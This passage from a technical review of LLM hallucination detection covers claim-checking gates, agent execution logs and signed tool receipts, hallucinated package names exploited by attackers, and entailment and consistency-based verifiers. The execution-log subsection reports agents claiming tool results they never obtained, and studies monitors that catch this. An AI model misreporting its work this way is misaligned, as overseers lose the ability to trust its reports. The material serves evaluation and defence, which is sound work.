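| GPT-4o-mini | 80.3% | 72.0% | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.9% | 58.7% | 4.29 | 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.9% | 45.7% | 7.15 | 6.67 |

These rates count rejected claims, which aren't necessarily false. After repair, at least 97% of each narrator's rejected claims had failed gate 4. All 841 of Sonnet's rejected claims failed it, and only one also failed another gate. In a smaller rerun, 138 of 139 claims that failed gate 4 had cited some evidence, but not the required kind. For example, a claim that a card's fee pays for itself may be true even if the narrator cites a comparison of cards instead of the break-even calculation. The gate does detect poor citations. In 22 of 25 sampled rejections, at least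 two of the three human raters agreed that the cited evidence didn't suit the claim.

Repair helped GPT-4o-mini most. Llama's small improvement could be due to chance, and Sonnet showed no clear gain from a second pass. Llama and Sonnet also ended up with fewer passing claims per explanation, so a pass rate can rise because the narrator drops claims instead of correcting them. Even after repair, about a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's explanations had no passing claims.

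The checker wrongly accepts some claims and wrongly rejects others. For example, it rejects a declared number of 2400.0 if the record contains 2400.00, because gate 3 compares strings, not values. In another sample of 25 claims, the checker rejected four that all three raters accepted, mainly because of such differences in format. Converting both strings to numbers before comparing them would fix this.

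The opposite error, passing a false claim, is harder to fix. The gates check only what the narrator declares, so a wrong dollar amount in the prose passes if the narrator leaves it off the list. One claim containing the phrase "general purchases", which was not an allowed name, passed because the narrator had declared nothing. Gate 4 requires no evidence for two of the six claim types, so a claim of either type with empty lists would pass all four gates, whatever its text. Gate 3 also uses one list of allowed numbers for the whole explanation, so one card's fee would pass if the narrator attributed it to another card.

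The gates took a median of about 9 microseconds to check a typical explanation with 14 claims on one processor core, and 99% of checks took no more than about 29 microseconds. A repair pass takes far longer than the check because it needs another call to the narrator.

Gupta also asked GPT-4o to choose the more useful of two explanations. One contained only claims that had passed the gates, while the other was unchecked and came from a narrator given only the summary. GPT-4o saw each of 150 pairs in both orders. It chose the explanation shown first in 83% of the 300 calls, and in 66% of pairs it changed its choice when the order changed. When its choice stayed the same, it mostly preferred the unchecked explanation. GPT-4o had no access to the evidence, so its choices don't measure the explanations' accuracy.

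### An agent's statements against its execution log

An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a calendar or a database. The software that runs the tools can log every call and its result. Checking an agent's report against the log can reveal results the agent never obtained.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 agents with simulated tools. Depending on the model, agents reported results without a successful tool call in 0% to 42.5% of runs. The surrounding software was partly responsible. In 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model made no tool call, the model had written its tool request and final answer together, and the software stopped at the answer without running the tool. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this software, but in 93.5% when it used its own calling format.

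Gurram's rule flagged a run if no tool had returned anything but the answer still asserted a result. Measured against a model judge, 96% of its flags were correct, and it found about two thirds of the cases. A rule that flagged any number missing from the log did much worse. Only 24% of the 62 GPT-4o-mini answers it flagged were wrong, compared with 56% of all GPT-4o-mini answers. Part of the problem was that its pattern also picked up list numbering and pieces of dates. These exact percentages are doubtful because the labels came from a crude string comparison that agreed with human annotators no better than chance. The whole monitor took about 7 microseconds per run.

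*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) adds a signature to the log entries. When a tool runs, the software creates a receipt containing an identifier, the tool's name, the number of results, and key facts such as senders or prices. The software also includes hashes of the input and output, which are short codes that change if the data change, and signs the receipt with a secret key. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but not the key, so it can't forge a receipt. It then tags each claim in its answer as a direct tool result, an inference, an outside source, an absence of results or an unsupported opinion.

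The checker looks up the receipt that each claim cites and verifies its signature. For a direct result, it compares the stated count and facts with those in the receipt. If the model claims a search found nothing, the recorded count must be zero. For an inference, the checker tests whether the premises appear in the receipt, but not whether the conclusion follows from them.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 simulated agent responses in four languages. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained one of six types of inserted error. The table compares the system's detection rates with those of regular expressions that flag, for example, numbers that differ from the tool's output.

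| Inserted error | Receipts | Regular expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 20% |
| Claim that nothing was found | 91.3% | 25% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% | 30% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% | 45% |
| Inference presented as a tool result | 82.3% | 15% |
| Source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% | 12% |

Each type makes up a sixth of the errors, so the detection rates average about 87% for receipts and 25% for regular expressions. Basu reports overall rates of 91% and 35%, which don't match these averages. The false positive rates were 4% for receipts and 8% for regular expressions, and the added delays were 12 and 2 milliseconds. If 2% of responses contained an error, an 87% detection rate and a 4% false positive rate would mean that only about three in ten flags were correct.

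Real errors may also be harder to catch. Basu created the "tool call that never happened" errors by inserting an identifier with no matching receipt, which a lookup easily detects, whereas the agents in Gurram's study only stated a result. The system also relies on the model to tag its claims, which models did in about 85% to 92% of responses. It treats an untagged response as unsupported, even if it is entirely true.

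Claims that the system marked "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7% of the time. Most of the exceptions arose because the tool's data were wrong, which checking a receipt can't detect. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) finds that fabrication typically starts when an agent first encounters faulty tool data and accepts it without noticing the problem. The agent's statement can then match the log and still be false.

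A tool can also work correctly but be called with the wrong details. Gurram replaced one detail in each agent's first tool call with a plausible alternative, such as Manchester for London, and the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. If the agent reports Manchester's temperature as London's, the number still matches the log, so a checker has to compare the details of the call with the user's request to catch the error. Gurram could automate that comparison because the test questions followed fixed templates.

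### Package names, and records with gaps

Programmers install packages of shared code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register the invented name and publish malicious code under it. This attack is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

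For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave about 40,000 programming prompts to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist. A 2024 study with the same prompts found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

A lookup catches an invented name only while nobody has registered it. Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study, 25 appeared in a registry within about six months, and at least one of those contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had once hosted malware, which the registries have since removed.

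Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, therefore add a second check. If a name exists on PyPI, a classifier examines the package's details, mainly the number of maintainers and whether it links to GitHub. In tests with two Llama models, the system flagged 179 names as hallucinated, and 90 of these existed on PyPI. Many of the 90 were probably false flags, though Raj and Sahu describe them as squatted names or low-quality lookalikes. Correct code often imports a package under a different name from the one used to install it, as when a programmer installs `Pillow` but imports `PIL`. The system reads import statements as well as install commands, and 54 of the 90 flags were for six such names, including 36 for `pil`.

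The system has a table of 24 such pairs but consults it only when PyPI lacks the name, so that an attacker can't use the table to avoid the classifier. Because `pil` is on PyPI, the system didn't consult the table. Errors in extracting package names caused other false flags. In "Install requests, flask and pandas.", an early version of the tool took "and" for a package and treated "pandas." with its full stop as a different name from "pandas". After Raj and Sahu rewrote the extractor and added the table, the share of prompts on which the first model ran out of attempts fell from 79% to about 30%, though the two sets of prompts were only partly the same. The classifier is still likely to flag genuine new packages, which may have no recorded maintainers or GitHub link for months.

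Churilov's study shows how much an unsuitable record can inflate a measured error rate. Its earlier versions compared names with lists from 2025 and treated import names as package names. When Churilov checked the live registries and corrected for import names, the hallucination rate fell by about a fifth for every model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corrections removed 296 of the 1,394 mentions that the earlier versions had counted as hallucinations:

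- 189 gave the correct import name of a package that exists.
- 51 were packages that already existed when the model named them.
- 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a package name.
- 11 had an unknown status, and one was a spelling variant of a real package.

Updating the lists would have removed only the 51. The import names needed a different correction, because even an up-to-date list of packages is the wrong record to check them against. The share of flags that are false would also grow as models improve, because models would invent names less often while the gaps in the list stayed the same.

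An item's absence from a record is good evidence that the model invented it only if the record should contain every genuine item. A complete execution log meets that condition for tool calls. PyPI doesn't meet it for Python packages, because companies also use private ones. Bibliographic databases also have gaps, so a lookup may fail to find a genuine reference.

A lookup should therefore be able to return "unknown". Churilov counted a name as absent only if two separate lookup methods both failed to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If the methods disagreed or a server failed to respond properly, the name's status was unknown. Churilov also compared each package's creation date with the time when the model produced the name, so that a name registered after the model invented it wouldn't count as a match. Similarly, in one version of the *FinVerBench* test for financial statements,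 the correct verdict is "not enough information" if an error lies in a field that the checker can't see.

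## Verification against a supplied text by a second model

Determining which of the two periods in the warranty text applies to the batteries requires comparing meaning, which a record lookup can't do. A verifier does this by estimating whether the source entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepted the source would have to accept the claim too. Developers mostly use such checks on answers that a model writes from supplied documents, as in retrieval-augmented generation, where software searches a document store and gives the model the results along with the question. In this section, a hallucination is a claim that the supplied text doesn't support, except where noted.

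### From an answer to a verdict

Most of these checkers work through the same steps, though some skip one or two:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
2. A program splits the source into passages, because many verifiers accept only a limited amount of text and tend to overlook one relevant sentence in a long document.
3. The verifier reads each claim beside each passage and estimates the probability that the passage entails the claim.
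4. The program keeps the highest of these probabilities as the claim's support score.
5. It accepts the claim if the score reaches a threshold, such as 0.5.
6. It combines the verdicts, often by flagging the whole answer if any claim fails.

For a claim c and passages p₁ to pₙ, the support score is:

support(c) = max over i of P(pᵢ entails c)

Taking the maximum makes sense because one passage can be enough to support a claim, while most of a document is irrelevant to it. Averaging would lower the claim's score for every irrelevant passage.

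In the warranty example, word overlap ranked the false answer, "Batteries are covered for 24 months from delivery", above the true one, "Battery cover lasts one year". An entailment model processes the claim and the source together, so its representation of each word depends on the surrounding words. It can connect "12 months" with the batteries and "24 months" with the general warranty. Its training data also includes many paraphrases that share few words. Given both sentences of the source, it should score the true answer high and the false one low.

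The outcome is less certain if the program splits the source into single sentences. The first sentence states the general 24-month warranty without mentioning batteries, so a verifier that receives only that sentence might reasonably assign a high score to the claim that the warranty includes them. Taking the maximum would keep that score and ignore the second sentence, which contradicts the claim. Some checkers therefore also record the highest probability of contradiction.

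### Three kinds of verifier

Developers train entailment models on pairs of texts, usually short, labeled "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". The model reads a pair in one pass and outputs a probability for each label without generating text, which makes it fast. However, checking a claim against a ten-page report is much harder than comparing two sentences.

MiniCheck (2024) is a small model trained largely on synthetic examples to check claims against documents. Its 770-million-parameter version reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims and documents with human labels. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025) reports 75.3% for GPT-4, and *HalluGuard* (2025) reports 77.4% for a later MiniCheck version with 7 billion parameters. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* estimates that checking the collection could cost $100 with GPT-4 but as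 little as $1 with a small model. In 2026, several companies released "decision models", which answer closed questions about a text with a probability instead of written output.

A general language model can also act as a judge. The developer supplies the source, the answer and an instruction that defines an error, and the model writes a verdict. A judge can take in a long source at once and apply a custom definition of error, such as one that allows true statements that aren't in the source. It usually costs more, and its verdicts depend on the prompt. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved all but one of the general models tested. Judges can also respond to irrelevant features, as GPT-4o did when it favoured whichever explanation came first.

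*SIRIN* (2026) compares several verifiers on RAGTruth, a set of model answers in which people marked the unsupported parts. DeBERTa and ModernBERT are encoders, the type of network most entailment models use. The table gives AUROC.

| Verifier | Answers to questions | Summaries | Text written from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned | 0.816 | 0.630 | 0.490 |
| ModernBERT-large, fine-tuned | 0.802 | 0.622 | 0.796 |
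| Qwen3-4B as a judge, prompt only | 0.761 | 0.642 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-4B as a judge, fine-tuned | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.934 |

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, moved the general model from roughly level with the encoders to far ahead of them. Size may account for some of the lead, since Qwen3-4B has about ten times as many parameters as the encoders. Its training examples probably also came from RAGTruth, in which case the gain may be smaller on other documents.

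On text written from data, DeBERTa did no better than guessing by AUROC, yet its F1 was 0.783. F1 is a common score that combines precision P and detection rate R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If 64% of the answers contained a hallucination, flagging every answer would give the same F1, so an F1 score means little without the base rate.

### Where the steps fail

Splitting an answer into claims can remove the context a claim needs. Seo and colleagues give the example "This is not considered overpopulation", which nobody can check without knowing what "this" refers to. When they assembled a test from 14 existing datasets, they showed a model each statement without its document and discarded about 42% of the examples because the model judged the statement ambiguous or unverifiable.

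Rewriting a claim to restore its context can change its meaning. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) checked comments from peer reviews against the reviewed papers. GPT-5.5 rewrote each comment as explicit premises without reading the paper, and Jev, a decision model made by TypeSafe, then checked each premise against the paper. For reviews of papers on language processing, annotators traced 58% of a sample of false alarms to the rewriting, which had added to, redirected or blurred what the reviewer wrote.

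The rewriting was still worth doing, because Jev's AUROC on whole comments was only 0.499, while the two-model system reached 0.630. GPT-5.5 scored 0.632 when it read the full paper for every comment, at about twice the cost. None of these results is strong. MiniCheck-7B did worse on the premises than on whole comments because it rejected many correct premises.

Splitting the source can separate the facts needed to check a claim. "Batteries are covered for half as long as the rest of the product" follows from the two warranty sentences together but from neither alone. Larger passages keep such facts together, but the verifier must then combine them, which small models do less well. On CoverBench, a set of complex claims, Seo and colleagues measured a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims) of 59.3 for MiniCheck-7B and 75.1 for OpenAI's o1 with worked examples.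 On claims from LLM-AggreFact, the scores were closer, at 82.0 and 85.4. Training can narrow the gap on complex claims. When Seo and colleagues trained another small model with 25,200 additional synthetic examples that required several facts, its CoverBench score rose from 58.5 to 66.0.

A threshold chosen on news articles may be too strict or too lenient for contracts, because a model's probabilities shift with the vocabulary and length of the text. The model may also be worse at checking the new kind of text. *FISCAL* (2025) found that MiniCheck-7B classified 72% of claims correctly on a set of financial documents, and 87% after further training on financial examples. On two other financial sets, accuracy rose less, from 69% to 76% and from 59% to 63%. The further training changed both the model and how its scores relate to the threshold, so these figures don't show how much each problem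 contributed to the errors.

An operator who can't retrain a verifier can still choose its threshold using labelled examples from the documents it will check. The operator then has to measure accuracy on different examples. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, do Rosario and Atef (2026) built a cascade from Jev and GPT-6 Astra. Its measured balanced accuracy was 1.72 points higher when they chose the threshold on the same claims they scored.

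### HallDetect: a small entailment model does the reading

Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, designed HallDetect to run on one consumer graphics card. A language model with 7 to 9 billion parameters copies up to ten claims out of the answer, so any further claims in a long answer go unchecked. The program divides the source five times, into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives up to 31 overlapping passages. A version of DeBERTa with 435 million parameters then reads every claim with every passage. The score for each claim subtracts the strongest contradiction from the strongest support:

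score(c) = max over i of P(pᵢ entails c) − max over j of P(pⱼ contradicts c)

For example, a summary might state that a mayor opposed a transit plan. The best supporting passage in the article has a support probability of only 0.18, while a sentence in which the mayor praises the plan has a contradiction probability of 0.86, so the claim scores 0.18 − 0.86 = −0.68. A reviewer can go straight to that sentence instead of rereading the article.

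HallDetect flags the whole answer if any claim scores zero or less. Otherwise it takes the geometric mean of the scores (for n claims, the nth root of their product) and flags the answer if the mean is 0.5 or lower. This works better for contradictions than for claims the source never mentions, because an unmentioned claim has low values for both probabilities and may score slightly above zero, say 0.02. If the answer also contains two claims that score 0.9, the mean is 0.25 and HallDetect flags it, but with nine such claims the mean is 0.62 and the answer passes.

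The main test used news summaries from the QAGS-CNN/DM dataset. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51.9% of the summaries in a standard version of this dataset contain hallucinations. The last column of the table uses that base rate to estimate the false positive rate, which the HallDetect paper doesn't give.

| Checker | Detection rate | Precision | F1 | Estimated false positive rate |
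|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallDetect, claims split by Gemma 2 | 96% | 64% | 0.771 | 58% |
| HallDetect, claims split by Mistral | 97% | 63% | 0.762 | 62% |
| HallDetect, claims split by Llama 3.1 | 100% | 58% | 0.734 | 78% |
| SelfCheck: comparison with five new summaries by Gemma 2 | 100% | 57% | 0.725 | 81% |
| DeBERTa on the whole article and summary | 52% | 83% | 0.638 | 11% |
| Flagging every summary | 100% | 52% | 0.683 | 100% |

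HallDetect has the highest F1, but it achieves this by flagging more than half of the faithful summaries. Its balanced accuracy is between about 61% and 69%, while the same DeBERTa model reaches about 70% in a single pass over the article and summary. The splitting therefore made the checker flag much more often, but these results don't show that it became better at telling faithful summaries from unfaithful ones. AUROC would help settle this, but Oukelmoun and colleagues tested only a fixed threshold.

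The general models did badly as judges here, with an F1 of 0.589 for Gemma 2 and 0.321 for Llama 3.1. All the language models tested were compressed to about 4 bits per parameter, which may have hurt their reasoning. On summaries of dialogue, HallDetect's precision was 22% at best. On biomedical questions, its F1 ranged from 0.455 to 0.672, depending on the model that split the claims, while a simple comparison of embeddings scored 0.603.

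The cost table counts the work for each answer. A generative pass, in which a model writes text, is the most expensive operation.

| Method | Generative passes | What the language model reads | Passes by a smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding comparison | 0 | Nothing | 2 (0.5 billion parameters) |
| DeBERTa on the whole text | 0 | Nothing | 1 (435 million) |
| Language model as a judge | 1 | The full source and the answer | None |
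| SelfCheck | 5 | The source, to write new summaries | 5 (0.5 billion) |
| HallDetect | 1 | The answer only | Up to 31 per claim (435 million) |

HallDetect saves computation by not passing the long source to the larger model. But checking ten claims may take 310 DeBERTa passes, many over the same sentences. Oukelmoun and colleagues didn't time any of the methods, and they acknowledge that a single call to a judge model that can process the whole source might be more efficient. They also didn't compare HallDetect with MiniCheck, which can check an answer's sentences without a generative pass.

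### How small and large verifiers compare now

LLM-AggreFact combines 11 datasets and averages the balanced accuracy on each, so a dataset with 358 claims counts as much as one with 16,371. Developers can run the test themselves and submit their scores. On 15 November 2026, decision models held the top five places on the leaderboard, from 78.5% for Liquid AI's d1-ultra to 79.5% for Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists these results and reports 79.51% for a system that combines two decision models with a general frontier model. Hobbs and Hinson are founders of Genstrata, which sells the system.

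Several of the leading models have 27 billion parameters, so they are small only compared with frontier models. The 9-billion-parameter nimble-v4 scored 77.8%, barely above the older MiniCheck-7B. Hobbs and Hinson's 95% confidence interval is about two points wide, so the order of the top five is close to meaningless.

On a sample of 2,992 claims, they compared their system with each of its three component models. They don't name the components.

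| Verifier | Unsupported claims flagged | Supported claims wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 67.8% | 10.5% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 66.6% | 11.0% | 77.8% |
| General frontier model | 79.5% | 20.3% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore | 77.5% | 17.5% | 80.0% |

The frontier model missed about a fifth of the unsupported claims and decision model A missed about a third, but the frontier model raised twice as many false alarms. If only 2% of claims were unsupported and these rates held, about one in nine of decision model A's flags would be right, compared with one in 13 or 14 of the frontier model's. Although the two have nearly the same balanced accuracy, an operator might prefer decision model A to limit false alarms or the frontier model to catch more errors.

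Vendors' own comparisons tend to favour their products. Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* ranks its own ProvenanceLLM first with a score of 0.77, followed by MiniCheck at 0.75 and products from Microsoft, Vectara and Google at 0.65 or below. MiniCheck took about a sixth of ProvenanceLLM's time (0.69 versus 4.27, listed as milliseconds but probably seconds). Sardana (2025), in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, tested five detectors on six sets of retrieval-based answers. Cleanlab's TLM, which wraps a general model in extra checks, came first or tied for first on all six. Sardana gives a university affiliation, but the study's code is in Cleanlab's repository, which makes the result hard to treat as independent.

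*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compares detection methods on 3,224 answers that three models wrote from supplied documents, some as long as 94,000 characters. The researchers, from Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University, had no product of their own to promote in the comparison. People labelled each sentence, and 35% of the answers contained a hallucination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge had the highest F1, 0.694, with a precision of 60% and a detection rate of 82%. A fine-tuned Mistral 7B reached 0.663. The same kind of fine-tuning gave an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, where the generated errors are easy to recognise by their length alone.

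Every detector did worse on long sources. The judge's F1 fell from 0.712 for documents under 1,000 characters to 0.621 for those over 5,000, while the fine-tuned model's fell from 0.725 to 0.504. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and the study didn't include MiniCheck or any decision model. Newer verifiers may well do better, but this drop is a good reason to test them on sources of realistic length.

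### Disputed labels

Scores near 80% could reflect errors in the labels as well as in the verifiers. Seo and colleagues looked for such errors in 1,749 examples, most from LLM-AggreFact's datasets. Four general models checked each claim, and people reviewed 344 cases in which a model disagreed with the label and gave plausible reasons. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all examples) and 159 ambiguous cases (9.1%). In one ambiguous case, the article refers to "United" and the claim to the "Red Devils". A reader who knows that this is Manchester United's nickname would call the claim supported.

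After the researchers corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous cases, MiniCheck-7B fell from second to fifth place among nine models. Its score rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but o1's rose from 72.7 to 85.4. The procedure probably favours general models, since people only reviewed cases where at least one of four such models gave a different answer from the label. It would miss any labelling error that all four models also made.

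The corrections matter most for small datasets. In the sample from AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, they reduced the number of claims labelled unsupported from 47 to 21. GauntletScore has its largest lead on this dataset, whose full test set has only 57 unsupported claims. It caught 33 of them and decision model A caught 21, so a few wrong labels could change that lead considerably.

Atasoy and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to check the labels in QAGS-CNN/DM, HallDetect's main test set. At least one model disagreed with the original label on 41 of 235 summaries. Two of the researchers adjudicated these cases and overturned 22 labels, or 9% of the whole set. When both models disagreed with the label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases. They saw the models' explanations before deciding, which may have swayed them.

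Annotators also overlook hallucinations. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a relabelling of RAGTruth that changed 1,546 cases. In 676 of them, the original annotators had marked no hallucination and the relabelling added at least one. About 39% of the newly marked passages generalise beyond the source, and 25% contain numerical or logical inconsistencies. Under the old labels, a verifier's correct flag on one of these passages counts as a false positive.

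Using a model to write the labels saves work but can hide a verifier's mistakes. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues tested a judge whose prompt included three worked examples. Its F1 was 0.929 against labels from a language model but 0.692 against human labels. The human labels weren't perfect either. Individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time in training, so the researchers combined several votes on each sentence.

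### When the source is wrong or out of date

Even a perfect verifier would pass a false claim that follows from a false source, such as the fake studies of bixonimania. Outdated sources are a more ordinary problem. Suppose the company cuts its battery coverage to six months for orders placed from October, but the document store still holds the old page. The verifier would pass the answer "Batteries are covered for 12 months" because it follows from that page, even though it is wrong for a customer who ordered in November. If the model correctly answered six months, the verifier would flag it.

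Sardana scores detectors on whether they find incorrect answers, regardless of what the source contains, because users ultimately care about correctness. Do Rosario and Atef instead count a true claim as unsupported if the supplied document doesn't entail it, and argue that checks on systems that answer from supplied documents need this rule. Their position is persuasive for a company's own documents. A customer who asks whether a warranty covers the battery wants the company's terms, not a model's answer based on what warranties usually offer. If the company's page is wrong, the company can correct it once for every future answer.

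How strongly a document's support indicates that a claim is true depends on whether the document sets the answer or only describes it. A current warranty page largely sets the terms of the warranty, so its support comes close to showing that a claim is true. A drug leaflet only describes what the drug does, and can be wrong even if it is official. A record lookup can detect an outdated warranty page by comparing its version and date with the customer's order, but to check the leaflet, someone has to look for evidence elsewhere.

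## Verification without evidence: asking the same model or another one

When an answer comes without a source text, an operator can still check it using what language models learned in training. The operator can ask the model how sure it is, ask it the same question several more times, ask a different model, or examine the network's internal activity while it writes. None of these checks uses information from outside a model. In this section, "hallucination" means a false answer, except where noted.

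### Asking a model how sure it is

The simplest method is to ask the model in the prompt for a confidence score from 0 to 100. A variant called P(True) shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability the model assigns to the word "True". This requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested stated confidence in 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote 200 questions with four options each. A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. They scored the models with the Brier score, where pᵢ is the stated confidence as a fraction and yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

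Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than this baseline, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

A good Brier score partly reflects accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. Its actual score was 0.103, which is better because it stated higher confidence when it was right than when it was wrong.

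Small models' stated confidence is much less informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A model may still contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a pattern of internal activity that tracked accuracy well but was almost unrelated to the pattern that tracked stated confidence.

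### Comparing several answers

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) introduced a method that needs only the model's text. The operator samples several more answers to the same question and checks whether they support the original. The idea is that details a model makes up tend to change from one answer to the next, while details it has learned stay the same.

But wording also changes when the meaning doesn't. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measure disagreement between meanings. Their method samples several answers, uses an entailment model to group those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups:

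SE = − Σ p(C) log₂ p(C)

Here p(C) is the share of answers in group C. If the operator can see the model's probabilities, they can replace the simple shares.

Suppose someone asks a model five times when a town's library opened, and it answers "1931", "In 1931", "It opened in 1931", "1934" and "1913". All five strings differ, so entropy over strings would be 2.32 bits, the maximum for five answers. Grouping by meaning leaves one group of three and two groups of one:

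SE = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 1.37 bits

The entropy would be 0.97 bits if the last two answers had both been 1934, and zero if all five had been 1931. A threshold of 1 bit would flag only the original set.

This calculation doesn't use the library's actual opening date. Agreement shows only that the model keeps producing the same answer. If the library opened in 1934 but a widely copied web page gives 1931, the model may well answer 1931 every time and pass with an entropy of zero.

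### How often a stable answer is wrong

Farquhar and colleagues aim their method only at confabulations, arbitrary errors that vary between samples. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) calls these "Flickering" hallucinations and errors that the model repeats "Ghost" hallucinations. It found Ghost hallucinations harder to detect, and the same prompt can produce either kind depending on the model. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, conclude that detection techniques detect consistency rather than correctness.

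Confident, repeated errors can be common on hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that graduate students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases, so high agreement barely indicated whether an answer was correct.

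Agreement was more useful for some other models. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote out its reasoning first, its majority answer was wrong 28% of the time at high agreement and 42% overall. In a small test of 48 questions, the corresponding error rates were 20% and 37% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 36% and 42% for the larger Claude Opus 4.7. An operator would have to measure these rates for each model before using agreement to accept answers.

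Some of the agreement also had nothing to do with what the questions asked about. When Ding shuffled the answer options, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content as before on only 56% of questions. A few of the answer keys may also be wrong, which would make the models look worse than they are.

The method has similar trouble with software agents. If a user asks for a flight to Sydney without giving a date, a model may fill in a plausible one. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) counts this as a hallucination because nothing the user wrote supports it. Models invented such details so consistently that semantic entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.64 on tasks like those in the training data and 0.46 on new ones.

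For errors that come from wrong knowledge, *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes comparison with outside evidence as the most direct detector.

### ConFactCheck: asking about one fact at a time

Sampling whole answers repeats a lot of text that nobody doubts. ConFactCheck, which Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025) describe in *Consistency Is the Key*, asks about individual facts instead:

1. A tagging program picks out the names, dates and numbers in the answer.
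2. A small model writes a question for each one, so that the tagged item is the expected reply.
3. A language model answers each question. It can be the model that wrote the text or a different one.
4. GPT-4.1-mini compares each reply with the original item and flags mismatches.
5. For matching replies, a statistical test examines the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens. If they are close to equal, the model was choosing almost at random, and the program flags the item anyway.

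For example, a text says that Argentina won the World Cup in "1978, 1986 and 2006". When asked for the years, the model outputs "1978, 1986 and 2022". The program flags the years but not "Argentina", so a reviewer knows which part to check.

The researchers compared ConFactCheck with the best version of SelfCheckGPT on three question sets, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all detection rates. ConFactCheck scored higher in three of the six comparisons, lower in two and the same in one. It made 3.8 model calls per answer, compared with 20 for SelfCheckGPT. With Llama, it took 9.5 seconds, compared with 13.4 for SelfCheckGPT, so it reduced the time much less than the number of calls.

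These scores look better than they are, because random guessing would score about the same as the share of answers that are hallucinated. In a further test with Phi-3 models, between 46% and 69% of the answers were hallucinations, and ConFactCheck scored from 0.62 to 0.76, only 0.04 to 0.17 above guessing. Which facts are checked seems to matter little, since asking about randomly chosen words worked almost as well as asking about names and dates.

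In the test across models, Llama and Qwen used their own knowledge to check biographies written by GPT-3. ConFactCheck scored 0.86 and 0.85, below SelfCheckGPT's 0.92 and 0.90.

One of the ConFactCheck failures that Gupta and colleagues list is arguably a success. A model correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but added that it dated from 1952, although it was built between 1871 and 1888. ConFactCheck flagged the date, but this counted as an error because the reference answer covered only the building's name.

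### Reading the model's internal activity

As a language model writes, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. A probe is a small classifier that reads this list, h, and estimates the probability that the token belongs to a hallucination:

p = σ(w · h + b)

The weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples, and the function σ converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1.

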